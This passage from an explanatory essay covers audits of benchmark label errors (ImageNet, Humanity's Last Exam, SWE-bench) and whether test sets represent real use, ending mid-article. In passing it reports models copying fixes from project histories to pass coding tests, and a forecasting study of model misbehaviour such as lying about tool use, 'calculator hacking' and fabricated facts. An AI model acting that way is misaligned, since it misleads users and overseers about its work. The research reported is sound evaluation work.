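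Label distributions have the same weakness. With five annotators, the share who say yes has a standard error of up to 22 percentage points. If the population were split 50/50 on every case, a system that reported that split exactly would still get an average Brier score of 0.05 because of who happened to be asked. Keeping all the labels preserves information that a majority vote discards, but evaluators need many more than five annotators per case before they can treat the recorded distribution as the true one.

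## What audits of benchmark labels have found

To use the formulas above, evaluators need to know what share of a test's labels are wrong, which they can learn only by checking the labels again. Auditors have done this for some of the best-known benchmarks and found error rates from well under 1% to more than 50%. The rates vary partly because the benchmarks differ in quality and partly because the auditors differed in which cases they checked and what they counted as an error.

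### Ten popular test sets

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) was the first large audit and covered ten test sets of images, text and audio. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller could not afford to have people check every case, so they used an algorithm to select cases for human review.

The algorithm, called confident learning, starts with a model that gives each case a probability for every possible label, without having trained on that case. By comparing these probabilities with the recorded labels, it estimates how often, say, a tiger carries the label "cheetah". Adding up such estimates gives a total number of errors, k. The algorithm then ranks the cases by

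(probability of the recorded label) − (probability of the likeliest other label)

and flags the k lowest.

Five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, reviewed each flagged case. For the two largest sets, they reviewed only a random sample of the flagged cases. They judged whether each case showed the recorded label, the algorithm's suggestion, both or neither. The researchers counted a label error if fewer than three workers saw the recorded label. On average across the ten sets, 51% of flagged cases had label errors. The estimated error rate for a whole set averaged 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, a set of doodles.

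ImageNet's test set has 50,000 photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. The workers confirmed 2,916 of the 5,440 flagged errors, which is 5.8% of the test set. Only 1,428 of these 2,916 photographs had one clearly better label. The workers accepted both the original label and the suggested alternative for 597, accepted neither for 293, and reached no majority for 598.

Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, a smaller image set. The word "destabilize" in the paper's title refers to what would happen with more errors. On the mislabelled images, larger models matched the wrong labels more often and the right labels less often than smaller models did. When the researchers raised the share of mislabelled images in the ImageNet test by 6%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

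These error rates are minimums. Nobody looked at the other 44,560 ImageNet photographs, and an algorithm that flags labels to which a model assigns low probability will miss any wrong label that the model also predicts.

### Relabelling all of ImageNet

Five years later, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 photographs. They trained seven annotators, who worked through related classes together, rewrote misleading class definitions and drew a box around each object. The annotators were not experts at telling similar species apart, but they could consult reference sites and suggestions from two vision models. In a second round, still under way when the paper came out, they rechecked their work against suggestions from language models that accept images.

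About 12% of the old labels were wrong. Of the mislabelled photographs, 2,763 had one valid label, 1,387 had several, and 1,886 showed nothing from the 1,000 classes. Some errors were obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier", but others required research. The annotators changed a "Saharan horned viper" to a sidewinder, a near-identical American snake, after tracing the photograph to a biologist in Utah.

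A third of the photographs had more than one valid label. One labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk and five other objects from the benchmark's list of labels. Earlier relabelling projects put the share between 11% and 22%, and different instructions to annotators explain part of the gap. The annotators at first labelled everything they could find, including objects a few dozen pixels wide that they could recognise only from context. The results depended on how hard each person looked, so the researchers switched to labelling only objects that stand out at first sight.

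The researchers left out photographs with no valid label and counted a model as correct if it gave any valid one. GPT-5.4's score rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, and two other multimodal language models gained 5.4 and 6.1 points. Supervised models, which learn from ImageNet's own training photographs and labels, gained at most 1.2 points. The best of them, EVA-02, went from 91.33% to 91.38%. The top and bottom of the ranking stayed the same, but the supervised model EffNetV2 fell from third place to fifth.

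### Had the supervised models learned the errors?

One explanation for the unequal gains is that the supervised models had learned ImageNet's labelling mistakes from the training set and were marked correct under the old labels when they repeated them. Volkov and colleagues report accuracy separately for photographs with valid and wrong old labels, which allows a test of this explanation. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

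| Photographs | GPT-5.4 | EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with the old label, all 48,114 | 34,902 | 43,943 |
| Correct by the new labels, 43,964 with a valid old label | 35,525 | 42,570 |
| Correct by the new labels, 4,150 with a wrong old label | 1,831 | 1,396 |

A model that matches a valid old label is also correct by the new labels, so EVA-02 can have matched at most 42,570 valid old labels. It matched 43,943 old labels in all, which means that at least 1,373 of those labels were wrong. EVA-02 therefore repeated at least 33% of the 4,150 errors, far more than it could have by guessing among 1,000 classes. For GPT-5.4, the same calculation gives a minimum of zero, so it doesn't show whether that model repeated any errors.

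A comparison between two models of equal skill makes it less likely that EVA-02 made the same mistakes as the original labellers simply because those photographs are confusing. On photographs with one valid label that matched the old label, EffNetV2 scored 93.8% and SigLIP2, which learned from images paired with text, scored 93.6%. Where the one valid label differed from the old label, EffNetV2 scored 36.7% and SigLIP2 43.0%. If confusing photographs were the only cause, both scores should have fallen by about the same amount.

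This evidence is weaker because the annotators saw suggestions from OpenCLIP, a model of the same general kind as SigLIP2, and later from multimodal language models. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that these suggestions could have influenced the annotators. If a suggestion led to a wrong label, related models that made the same mistake would be marked right, and a supervised model that answered correctly would be marked wrong. A fairer test would have people relabel a random sample of the disputed photographs without seeing any model's suggestion. Supervised models probably learned some of the errors, but the size of the effect is uncertain without such a test.

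Errors also pass from ImageNet to test sets built on its classes. To estimate how many, the researchers took images on which GPT-5.4 and a SigLIP2 model gave the same answer. On ImageNet, that shared answer differed from the new labels 2% to 5% of the time, depending on the classes. On six derived sets, it differed from the recorded labels 5% to 15% of the time, and the researchers attribute the excess to wrong labels. For ImageNet-Sketch, a set of about 51,000 drawings, the excess is 2,861 images. The method assumes that the two models agree on a wrong answer no more often on the derived sets than on ImageNet. That is doubtful for a set such as ImageNet-A, whose makers chose photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

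### Why hard tests collect wrong answers

Benchmark makers now often look for questions that current models cannot answer. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) this way, with 2,500 expert-written questions from many disciplines. Writers submitted each question with its answer, and the question went forward only if leading models failed to give the writer's answer.

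A model can fail to match the recorded answer because the question is hard or because the recorded answer is wrong. Suppose writers submit 10,000 questions, 5% of them with wrong recorded answers, and the test keeps only the questions that a set of models fails. If the models can solve 90% of the questions, they fail 950 of the 9,500 with correct recorded answers. They match the recorded answer on perhaps 2% of the 500 with wrong ones, so the test keeps 490 of those. The finished test then has 1,440 questions, and 34% of its recorded answers are wrong.

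In general, if e is the share of wrong keys among the submissions, a the models' true accuracy and m their chance of matching a wrong key, the share of wrong keys after filtering is

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)(1 − a)].

When a benchmark keeps only the questions that models fail, stronger models increase the share of wrong answer keys, because they remove more of the sound questions and hardly any of the wrong ones. The share of surviving keys that are wrong would be 9% if the models could solve half the submissions, and 51% if they could solve 95%. This filter therefore needs careful human review after it, but the reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify an answer's full justification if that would take more than five minutes.

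### How many answers in Humanity's Last Exam are wrong

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), the auditors checked the answers to all 321 of these questions that had no image, using their own agent, Crow, and independent experts. Published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers and supported about half. The verdict on the remaining fifth depended on interpretation.

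*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces some of the questions. One question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the recorded answer is oganesson. The auditors objected that only five atoms of oganesson have ever existed, that theory predicts it is a solid, and that lists of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. Another is how long a sterile single-dose ampoule remains usable once opened, and the recorded answer is one hour. The auditors read the pharmacy standard as applying that limit to vials and requiring an ampoule's contents to be used immediately.

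The makers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with 18% of the answers. Phan and colleagues report 15.4% for the whole exam. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's. Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore come from the rule for counting errors, although the two reviews also covered different questions.

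The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its explanation separately, and several models attempted each question eight times. A second group of experts reviewed the first group's judgments and the models' attempts, and accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams then proposed repairs for flawed questions, and the final reviewers accepted 1,143 in revised form. They could not settle the other 689, often because the question depended on an unstated convention or on specialist knowledge they lacked.

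Many of the repairs concern only the explanation, which does not affect a model's score, so this split does not show that 73% of the answers were wrong. The published scores give a better estimate of how many repairs could affect a score. On the questions without images, GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 points on those whose wording or answer had changed. Since the gain comes from the changed questions, they must make up about 26% of the questions without images (9.95/38.04). The scores of four other models give the same figure.

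All seven models in the published results gained between 7.8 and 11.5 points, and their order did not change. Gemini 3 Pro still led, rising from 40.4% to 48.2%. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

The results also fit the account of how hard tests end up with wrong answer keys. A question that survived the filter only because its key was wrong should be easier than the rest once the key is corrected. After the repairs, Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the changed questions and, by subtraction, about 24% on the others. GPT-5.2 scored 52% and about 40%. Gemini 3 Pro scored almost the same on both sets.

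The same pattern could arise if the reviewers tended to favour the models' answers, and one of the repairs shows how that might happen. The question is about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The task is to give the acceptance rate when the two models are identical. The original answer was below 1, because rounding on real hardware makes two runs of one model differ slightly. The reviewers changed it to exactly 1, which is what the formula gives. An engineer could defend either answer, but a language model is more likely to give the textbook answer of 1.

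Many of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and they tested two of them. One, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, gained 8.2 points, fewer than most of its competitors, so the repairs do not seem to have favoured it.

The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes how the company tests models, includes HLE-Diamond in the current index and lists the original exam among older tests. Scores on the two sets are not directly comparable, because the selection changes the difficulty of the questions as well as the number of wrong answer keys.

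### Programming tasks with faulty tests

In programming benchmarks, a wrong "label" is usually a software test that rejects correct code or accepts incorrect code. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such tests. Engineers reviewed 1,699 bug reports, with three reviewing each, and kept 500.

When models were scoring about 80% on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI wanted to know if the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks. The audit did not cover the benchmark's other 362 tasks, so at least 16% of all 500 are seriously flawed.

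Just over a third of the 138 tasks had overly strict tests. One such task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user had asked for its diagrams to show the types that programmers declare for their variables. The developer who made the change wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the project's tests load that function by name, but the name does not appear in the bug report. A model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before the tests check its diagrams.

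A further 18.8% had tests for work that was not in the task description. In one task, the original developer had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function at once. The description mentions only one of them, but the tests check all three.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how OpenAI later audited that benchmark's 731 public tasks too. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This procedure found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks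 were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The best model at the time nevertheless passed 80.3% of the tasks, although no model could score above 70% if 30% of them were impossible. Some of the broken tasks are too easy, because their tests check so little that incomplete work passes. The agents put 4.1% of all tasks in this group, and the engineers put 9.4%. That leaves 23.3% of tasks with other faults by the agents' count and 24.7% by the engineers'. If all of those were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 77% or 75%, respectively.

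To earn the last few points, a model must pass tests that it should have failed. It can sometimes guess the function name that a strict test expects, or it may have seen the original fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

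### When correction changes the ranking

Correcting a benchmark's labels changes the order of two systems only when their gains differ by more than the gap between their scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gains differed by less than 4 points, and no model overtook the one above it. Five models in the middle of the ImageNet ranking were within 2.2 points of one another, and gains that differed by about 2 points reordered them.

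Larger changes occurred in text-to-SQL, where a system translates English questions into SQL, a database query language. The grader usually runs the system's query and an annotator's reference query and compares the results, so a correct query can fail if the reference query is wrong. Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8% of the questions in a small version of BIRD, one of the main benchmarks. They corrected part of the larger benchmark and re-ran 16 open-source systems on it. Scores changed by −7% to +31% of their original value, and some systems moved nine places in the ranking.

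A buyer who relied on the original ranking could easily have picked the wrong system. On ImageNet or Humanity's Last Exam, the buyer would still have picked the leading model but misjudged how good it was.

### Errors that audits miss or add

Many audits begin with answers that the grader rejected. This is a sensible way to find faults that lower scores, but it can miss tests that accept bad work, because those produce no failures to investigate. If auditors correct only wrongful rejections, scores can only rise or stay the same. The corrected scores then make models look better than the original scores suggested, whether or not they are.

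*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, used Claude to examine 100 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks and found that the most common fault was tests that were too lenient. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. Another task has a test that demands a wrong answer. The program's "is not one of" operator behaved exactly like "is one of", and the benchmark copied the program's tests from before the developers noticed the bug. A single model did most of the judging, which weakens the audit, but the results still give reason to think that OpenAI's filter, which relied partly on failed attempts, missed many lenient tests among the 445 tasks it did not flag.

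The engineers in OpenAI's audit also saw only flagged tasks. They knew each task was already under suspicion, and "not broken" was not the most common verdict on any of the 286. Without some sound tasks in the mix, nobody can tell how often these reviewers would wrongly call one broken. They formed a first opinion before seeing the automatic analysis, which helps but does not remove the expectation of finding a fault.

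Experts can also disagree about what makes a task broken, even when they agree on the facts. Programmers often have to infer what a colleague wants from the code nearby, so one reviewer may call a vague task unfair and another realistic. OpenAI's agents spent more effort looking for such clues than a reader of the task description could, which may be why they judged fewer tasks to be broken. When the agents and the engineers classified the faults, their judgments overlapped in 74% of cases. A single error rate doesn't show which standard for a broken task was used, so it is more useful to report a range, such as 27% to 34%, with the rule behind each figure.

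Models can help with relabelling as long as people do not defer to them. In an earlier study by members of the ImageNet team, annotators reconsidered difficult images where GPT-4o's answers differed from theirs. In about half the cases they accepted the model's answer or added it to their own, and in the rest they kept their label unchanged. An audit that adopted all of GPT-4o's answers would have corrected many labels and made about as many others wrong. The simplest protection is to have experts write down an answer before they see the recorded label or a model's suggestion.

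### Getting the most from expert time

Checking labels at random is the slowest way to find errors, and filters shorten the search considerably. At ImageNet's error rate of 12%, a reviewer checking at random would look at about eight photographs to find each wrong label, and a panel of five would make about 42 judgments.

| Audit | Cases reviewed | Errors confirmed | Reviews per case | Reviews per error |
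|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues, ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5 | 9.3 |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 82 | at least 6 | at least 10.1 |
| OpenAI, SWE-Bench Pro, engineers | 286 | 249 | 5 | 5.7 |
| OpenAI, SWE-Bench Pro, agents and researcher | 286 | 200 | 1 | 1.4 |

Reviewing a photograph takes far less time than reviewing a software project, so the ImageNet row can't be compared with the others in terms of hours. The two SWE-Bench Pro rows are the most informative because they cover the same tasks. When agents investigated and a researcher made one decision per task, the audit found four times as many broken tasks per human judgment as it did with a panel of five engineers. However, it found fewer broken tasks in total, especially ones with lenient tests. An auditor could get most of the benefit of both methods by having one expert judge each case after the agents investigate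 it, and calling in others only when the expert and the agents disagree.

Filters can also use answers that a leaderboard has already collected. Psychologists who analyse exams with item response theory, a family of statistical models of ability and difficulty, expect stronger candidates to do better on each question. Suppose the five best of ten models all answer B, two of the weakest answer C, and the key is C. Weaker models then do better than stronger ones on this question, most likely because the key is wrong. Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used such patterns to choose questions from nine benchmarks for expert review. In the best case, 84% of the questions they flagged had a problem.

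This method takes little extra work when many models' results on the test are already available. It cannot find a wrong key that matches the strong models' answers, and it may flag a sound question that tests an unusual skill. Models' confidence is another signal that is easy to collect. Zhai and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's confidence matched its accuracy much better on the repaired questions than on the original versions. When the grader rejects an answer that a usually reliable model gave with high confidence, that answer is therefore worth checking early.

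Auditors need to check solutions that passed, as well as those that failed, to find tests that are too lenient. They can start with tasks that weak systems pass and strong ones fail, or have an agent write a deliberately incomplete solution and check whether it passes the tests. An expert then needs to examine only the incomplete solutions that pass.

For most benchmarks, the best way to use limited expert time is probably to have agents investigate cases flagged by several different signals, have one expert judge each of those cases blind, and use the remaining expert hours to check a random sample of the rest. The random sample will turn up few errors per hour, but without it nobody can estimate how many the filters missed. For example, if engineers checked 60 of the 445 unflagged tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and found 6 broken, the best estimate would be about 45 broken tasks among the 445,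 with a plausible range of roughly 20 to 90. Adding those 45 to the 249 already found would raise the estimated error rate from 34% to about 40%.

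## Whether the test cases represent the cases of use

Even if every label is correct, a score applies only to the mix of cases in the test.

A test set is representative for a claim if a system's average result on it equals, apart from chance, its average result over the cases the claim covers. For AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, write the second average as

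T(a) = E[m(a, s)], with s drawn from P_deploy,

where a is the agent, s a scenario, m the measured result and P_deploy the distribution of use.

The right distribution of use depends on the claim. The bank with the fraud filter has to specify whose messages count and under what conditions the filter will process them. If the live filter receives only the first 200 characters of each message, a test on complete messages is unrepresentative even if it contains the right messages.

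### How benchmark makers choose cases

The surest way to make a test representative is to draw its cases at random from the cases of use. The bank can do this because it can list every message it received last month and have a computer pick 1,000 at random. Someone who wants to test "mathematical reasoning" has no such list, so the test usually consists of questions that somebody found, wrote or selected.

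In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and 7.0% used random sampling alone. A further 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, the use of data that are easy to get. One example is the reuse of questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so the questions do not test how well a model copes with larger ones.

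Goldman and Tsotsos classify most image test sets as quota samples. The makers decide how many images each class needs and then fill the classes with whatever they can find, often through a search engine. This controls the balance between classes but not the conditions within them, so most images of boats, for example, may show them in sunshine. The statistician Jerzy Neyman found the same weakness in a sample of Italian towns, which gave poor estimates for every characteristic that the samplers had not controlled.

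Convenience also affects which subjects get tests. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to US occupations. They used a language model for the matching and found about 90% agreement when people checked a sample. The tasks were concentrated in computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the tasks and law for 0.3%, although most work in both fields is digital. The researchers attribute this concentration to programming tasks being easy to specify and check.

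Comparing the test cases with employment is sensible if the claim is that agents can do the economy's work. The comparison should be with actual usage if the claim is about the tasks people currently give to agents, and that usage may also consist largely of programming.

### Reweighting a score

Suppose a system is right on 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones. If 80% of the test cases are easy, it scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90%. If only 40% of the cases in use are easy, its accuracy in use is 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 70 = 80%.

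Evaluators who know both mixes can repair the score by giving each test case a weight:

w = (share of its kind in use) / (share of its kind in the test).

An easy case then counts 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 times, and a hard one 0.6/0.2 = 3 times. In a test with 1,000 cases, the system gets 760 of the 800 easy cases right and 140 of the 200 hard ones. The weighted total is 760 × 0.5 + 140 × 3 = 800, or 80%. Weighting makes the result less precise, because it now depends mostly on the 200 hard cases. Its 95% margin of error is 3.9 points, compared with 2.5 for a test with 1,000 cases drawn at random from use.

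*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) treats a model's failure rate in each category of harm as a conditional probability and combines it with how often that category comes up in practice. A 1% failure rate affects far more people in a common category than in a rare one. The paper describes this as leaving the ranking of models unchanged, which is true within each category, but it can change the overall ranking. Suppose model A fails on 1% of prompts in a common category and 5% in a rare one, while model B fails on 2% in both. If the test prompts are split equally between the two categories, A fails 3% of the time and B 2%. If the common category makes up 90% of use, A fails 1.4% of the time and B still fails 2%, so A is the safer model.

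Reweighting assumes that the system does as well on each kind of case in use as it does in the test. If the hard cases are harder in use than in the test, and the system gets only 60% of the ones in use right, its accuracy in use is 74%, but the reweighted score is still 80%. Dividing the cases into narrower kinds reduces this problem but leaves fewer test cases of each kind.

Reweighting cannot correct for kinds of case that the test lacks, because the formula would divide by their share of the test, which is zero. If such cases make up a share u of use, and accuracy on the rest is a, overall accuracy can be anywhere from (1 − u)a to (1 − u)a + u. With 10% of use untested and 90% accuracy on the rest, accuracy in use is between 81% and 91%. More test cases of the kinds already included would not narrow this range. To narrow it, evaluators need either some cases of the missing kinds or a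 good reason to think that the system handles them like the others.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

Two test sets can differ even if their makers follow the same procedure. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Like the original makers, they took images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and they kept to roughly the same upload dates. Mechanical Turk workers then checked the images under instructions modelled on the original ones. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the 10,000 new photographs than on the old test set. The model that did best on the old set dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

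The ranking hardly changed, and a straight line predicted the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

The slope is above 1, so the more accurate models tended to lose slightly less on the new images. This is evidence against the explanation that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images. Such tuning should have inflated the scores of later models most, so those models should have lost the most on new images.

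The researchers suspected the choice of images instead. They had recorded each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. They built three test sets from the same pool of candidates, using different rules to select the images, and removed any wrong labels they found.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the old test (points) |
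|---|---|---|
| Match the old test's selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Take images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Take the images with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 |

Changing the rule alone moved accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst of nearly all the modern image networks tested.

The new test was harder than the old one even though the frequencies had been matched. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explained why in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the measured frequencies were noisy. Suppose eight of ten workers pick an image. If it comes from the old test, whose makers had already removed unclear images, its true frequency is probably higher than 80%, but if it comes from the unfiltered Flickr pool, where unclear images are common, its true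 frequency is probably lower. Matching the two therefore pairs a clear old image with a less clear new one.

Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers and measured an average frequency of 85.2% for the old test and 80.7% for the new one. They estimated that this mismatch explained 8.1 points of the 11.7-point drop, leaving 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) unexplained.

Their correction is a form of reweighting that uses selection frequency in place of "easy" and "hard". Reweighting can leave more of a difference unexplained when evaluators have measured the characteristic badly. Weights taken directly from the 40 workers' answers left 5.7 points unexplained, and the figure fell to 3.6 only after the researchers modelled the remaining noise.

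*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to photographs with several valid labels, which are more common in the new set. Workers may pick such photographs less often, so this explanation could overlap with the earlier one, and their contributions cannot simply be added. Under either explanation, much of the drop came from how people selected or scored the images. Both 82.9% and 72.2% are sound measurements of the same model on slightly different populations, but neither is its accuracy on photographs in general.

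### Safety prompts and ordinary traffic

Safety tests for current language models use prompts unlike most of what users write. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared two common sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a measure based on shared words, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but 0.057 to the user queries. A measure based on meaning gave 0.19 and 0.055.

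These figures show less than they might seem to, because any test on a single theme would probably produce similar ones. A hundred recipe requests also resemble one another more than they resemble general traffic. The figures also do not measure how much a model's failure rate differs between the two groups. Kaur adds that the user queries represent ordinary use, which is only part of what a deployed model receives. The benchmarks may be close to what real attackers write, but nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare them with.

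A model that passes every test prompt could still fail often in use, because all its failures could be on requests that the test rarely includes. A perfect result therefore supports a claim about use only if evaluators can give a reason to expect similar failure rates on the test prompts and on users' requests.

### Whether agent rankings transfer

A buyer who only has to choose between systems could tolerate a misleading average if the systems ranked in much the same order on new cases, as they did on ImageNet. The evidence for agents is less reassuring, but also much more limited.

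*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) examines a contest to build agents that help maintain industrial equipment, such as chillers. All teams used the same language model. They could improve how the agent planned its work, how it carried out a plan, or both, in separate tracks. The organisers took each team's best entry on 11 public scenarios and ran it on 11 hidden ones about unfamiliar types of equipment.

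Among the 20 planning teams, the rank correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average fell from a public score of 54.0% to a hidden score of 42.7%. Among the 13 execution teams, the average hardly changed, but the correlation was −0.13. The team with the highest public score fell from 72.7% to 45.5%, while two other teams rose from 45.5% to 63.6%.

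The contest's organisers conclude that public execution scores "carry no signal about hidden performance", which is too strong a conclusion for so small a test. The leader's score of 72.7% is 8 scenarios out of 11. If an agent had a 55% chance of success on each scenario, its score would have a standard error of 15 points, enough to change the order of closely matched teams. The fall in the planning average may also be partly due to chance, because a team's best public entry was probably a lucky one.

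Some of the same researchers are more cautious in a later paper, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026). They give the execution correlation a 95% interval from −0.64 to 0.45 and treat it as only suggestive. They also cite an analysis of six agent benchmarks in which the rankings on different benchmarks had correlations between 0.32 and 0.85.

The researchers propose that evaluators directly measure how well a ranking of agents predicts their order on new cases. An evaluator can set aside random scenarios or a whole type of equipment, or reword the tasks, and then check whether the order changes. The researchers say the evidence is still too limited to confirm their position. However, the test takes little work, and a buyer can run it on any benchmark that publishes results for each case. If the leading agent changes when chillers are left out, the ranking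 is a poor guide to how the agents will do on pumps.

The contrast with ImageNet is to be expected, because a ranking is likely to hold on new cases if the systems differ greatly and the test is large. ImageNet's rebuilt test had 10,000 images, and the models' accuracy on the old test ranged from 21% to 83%. The contest had neither a large test nor large differences between systems.

### Replaying real conversations

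A developer whose earlier model is in use has a record of what users ask it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used such records at OpenAI to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. They took a random sample of conversations with an old model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of tools. The share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour was the forecast. After the new model's release, they used the same grader to measure the actual rates.

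The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The final forecasts were therefore blind, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model. The researchers made their forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect.

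They compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Both methods predicted whether each of nine kinds of disallowed content would become more or less common at each of three releases. In 13 of these 27 cases, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

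The simulation's advantage is real but smaller than those percentages suggest. Only 4 of the 13 cases come from the blind forecasts. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where neither model failed on any prompt, so the test could not predict a direction. A developer also cannot know in advance which rates will change by a factor of at least 1.5, and in the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times.

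A simpler method is to assume that every rate will stay the same as with the previous model. The researchers had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than this baseline for GPT-5.4, but overall it was not. The simulation's forecast was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It was closer for 8 of the 11 whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

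| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

"Calculator hacking" is when a model uses the web browser for arithmetic while acting as if it had searched. A developer who relied on the forecast would have expected the behaviour almost to disappear, but it tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast rate.

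To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so they could not have come from a change in what users asked. The sampled conversations were representative, but the software for the replays differed from the software that ChatGPT users had. Without that difference, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

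Conditions are harder to reproduce for agents, whose actions depend on files and websites as they were at the time. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, a language model simulated the results that the agent's tools would have returned. A second model tried to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. At first, the second model picked the wrong session 11.6% of the time. Its error rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, when the simulator had access to the original session, the code and past tool results.

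The forecasts also apply to a limited population. The ChatGPT data came only from users who allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models, and it excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and developers who use the models through their own software. OpenAI describes the method as a general way to predict any property of a model in use, but forecasts for the excluded users and conversations would need to be checked separately. So would forecasts for a model with new abilities, because people may ask it for things that no earlier user requested.

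Outsiders can replay public conversations, but the results are less accurate. When Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. Using real conversations of either kind also makes a model less likely to recognise that it is being tested.

### Rare and severe failures

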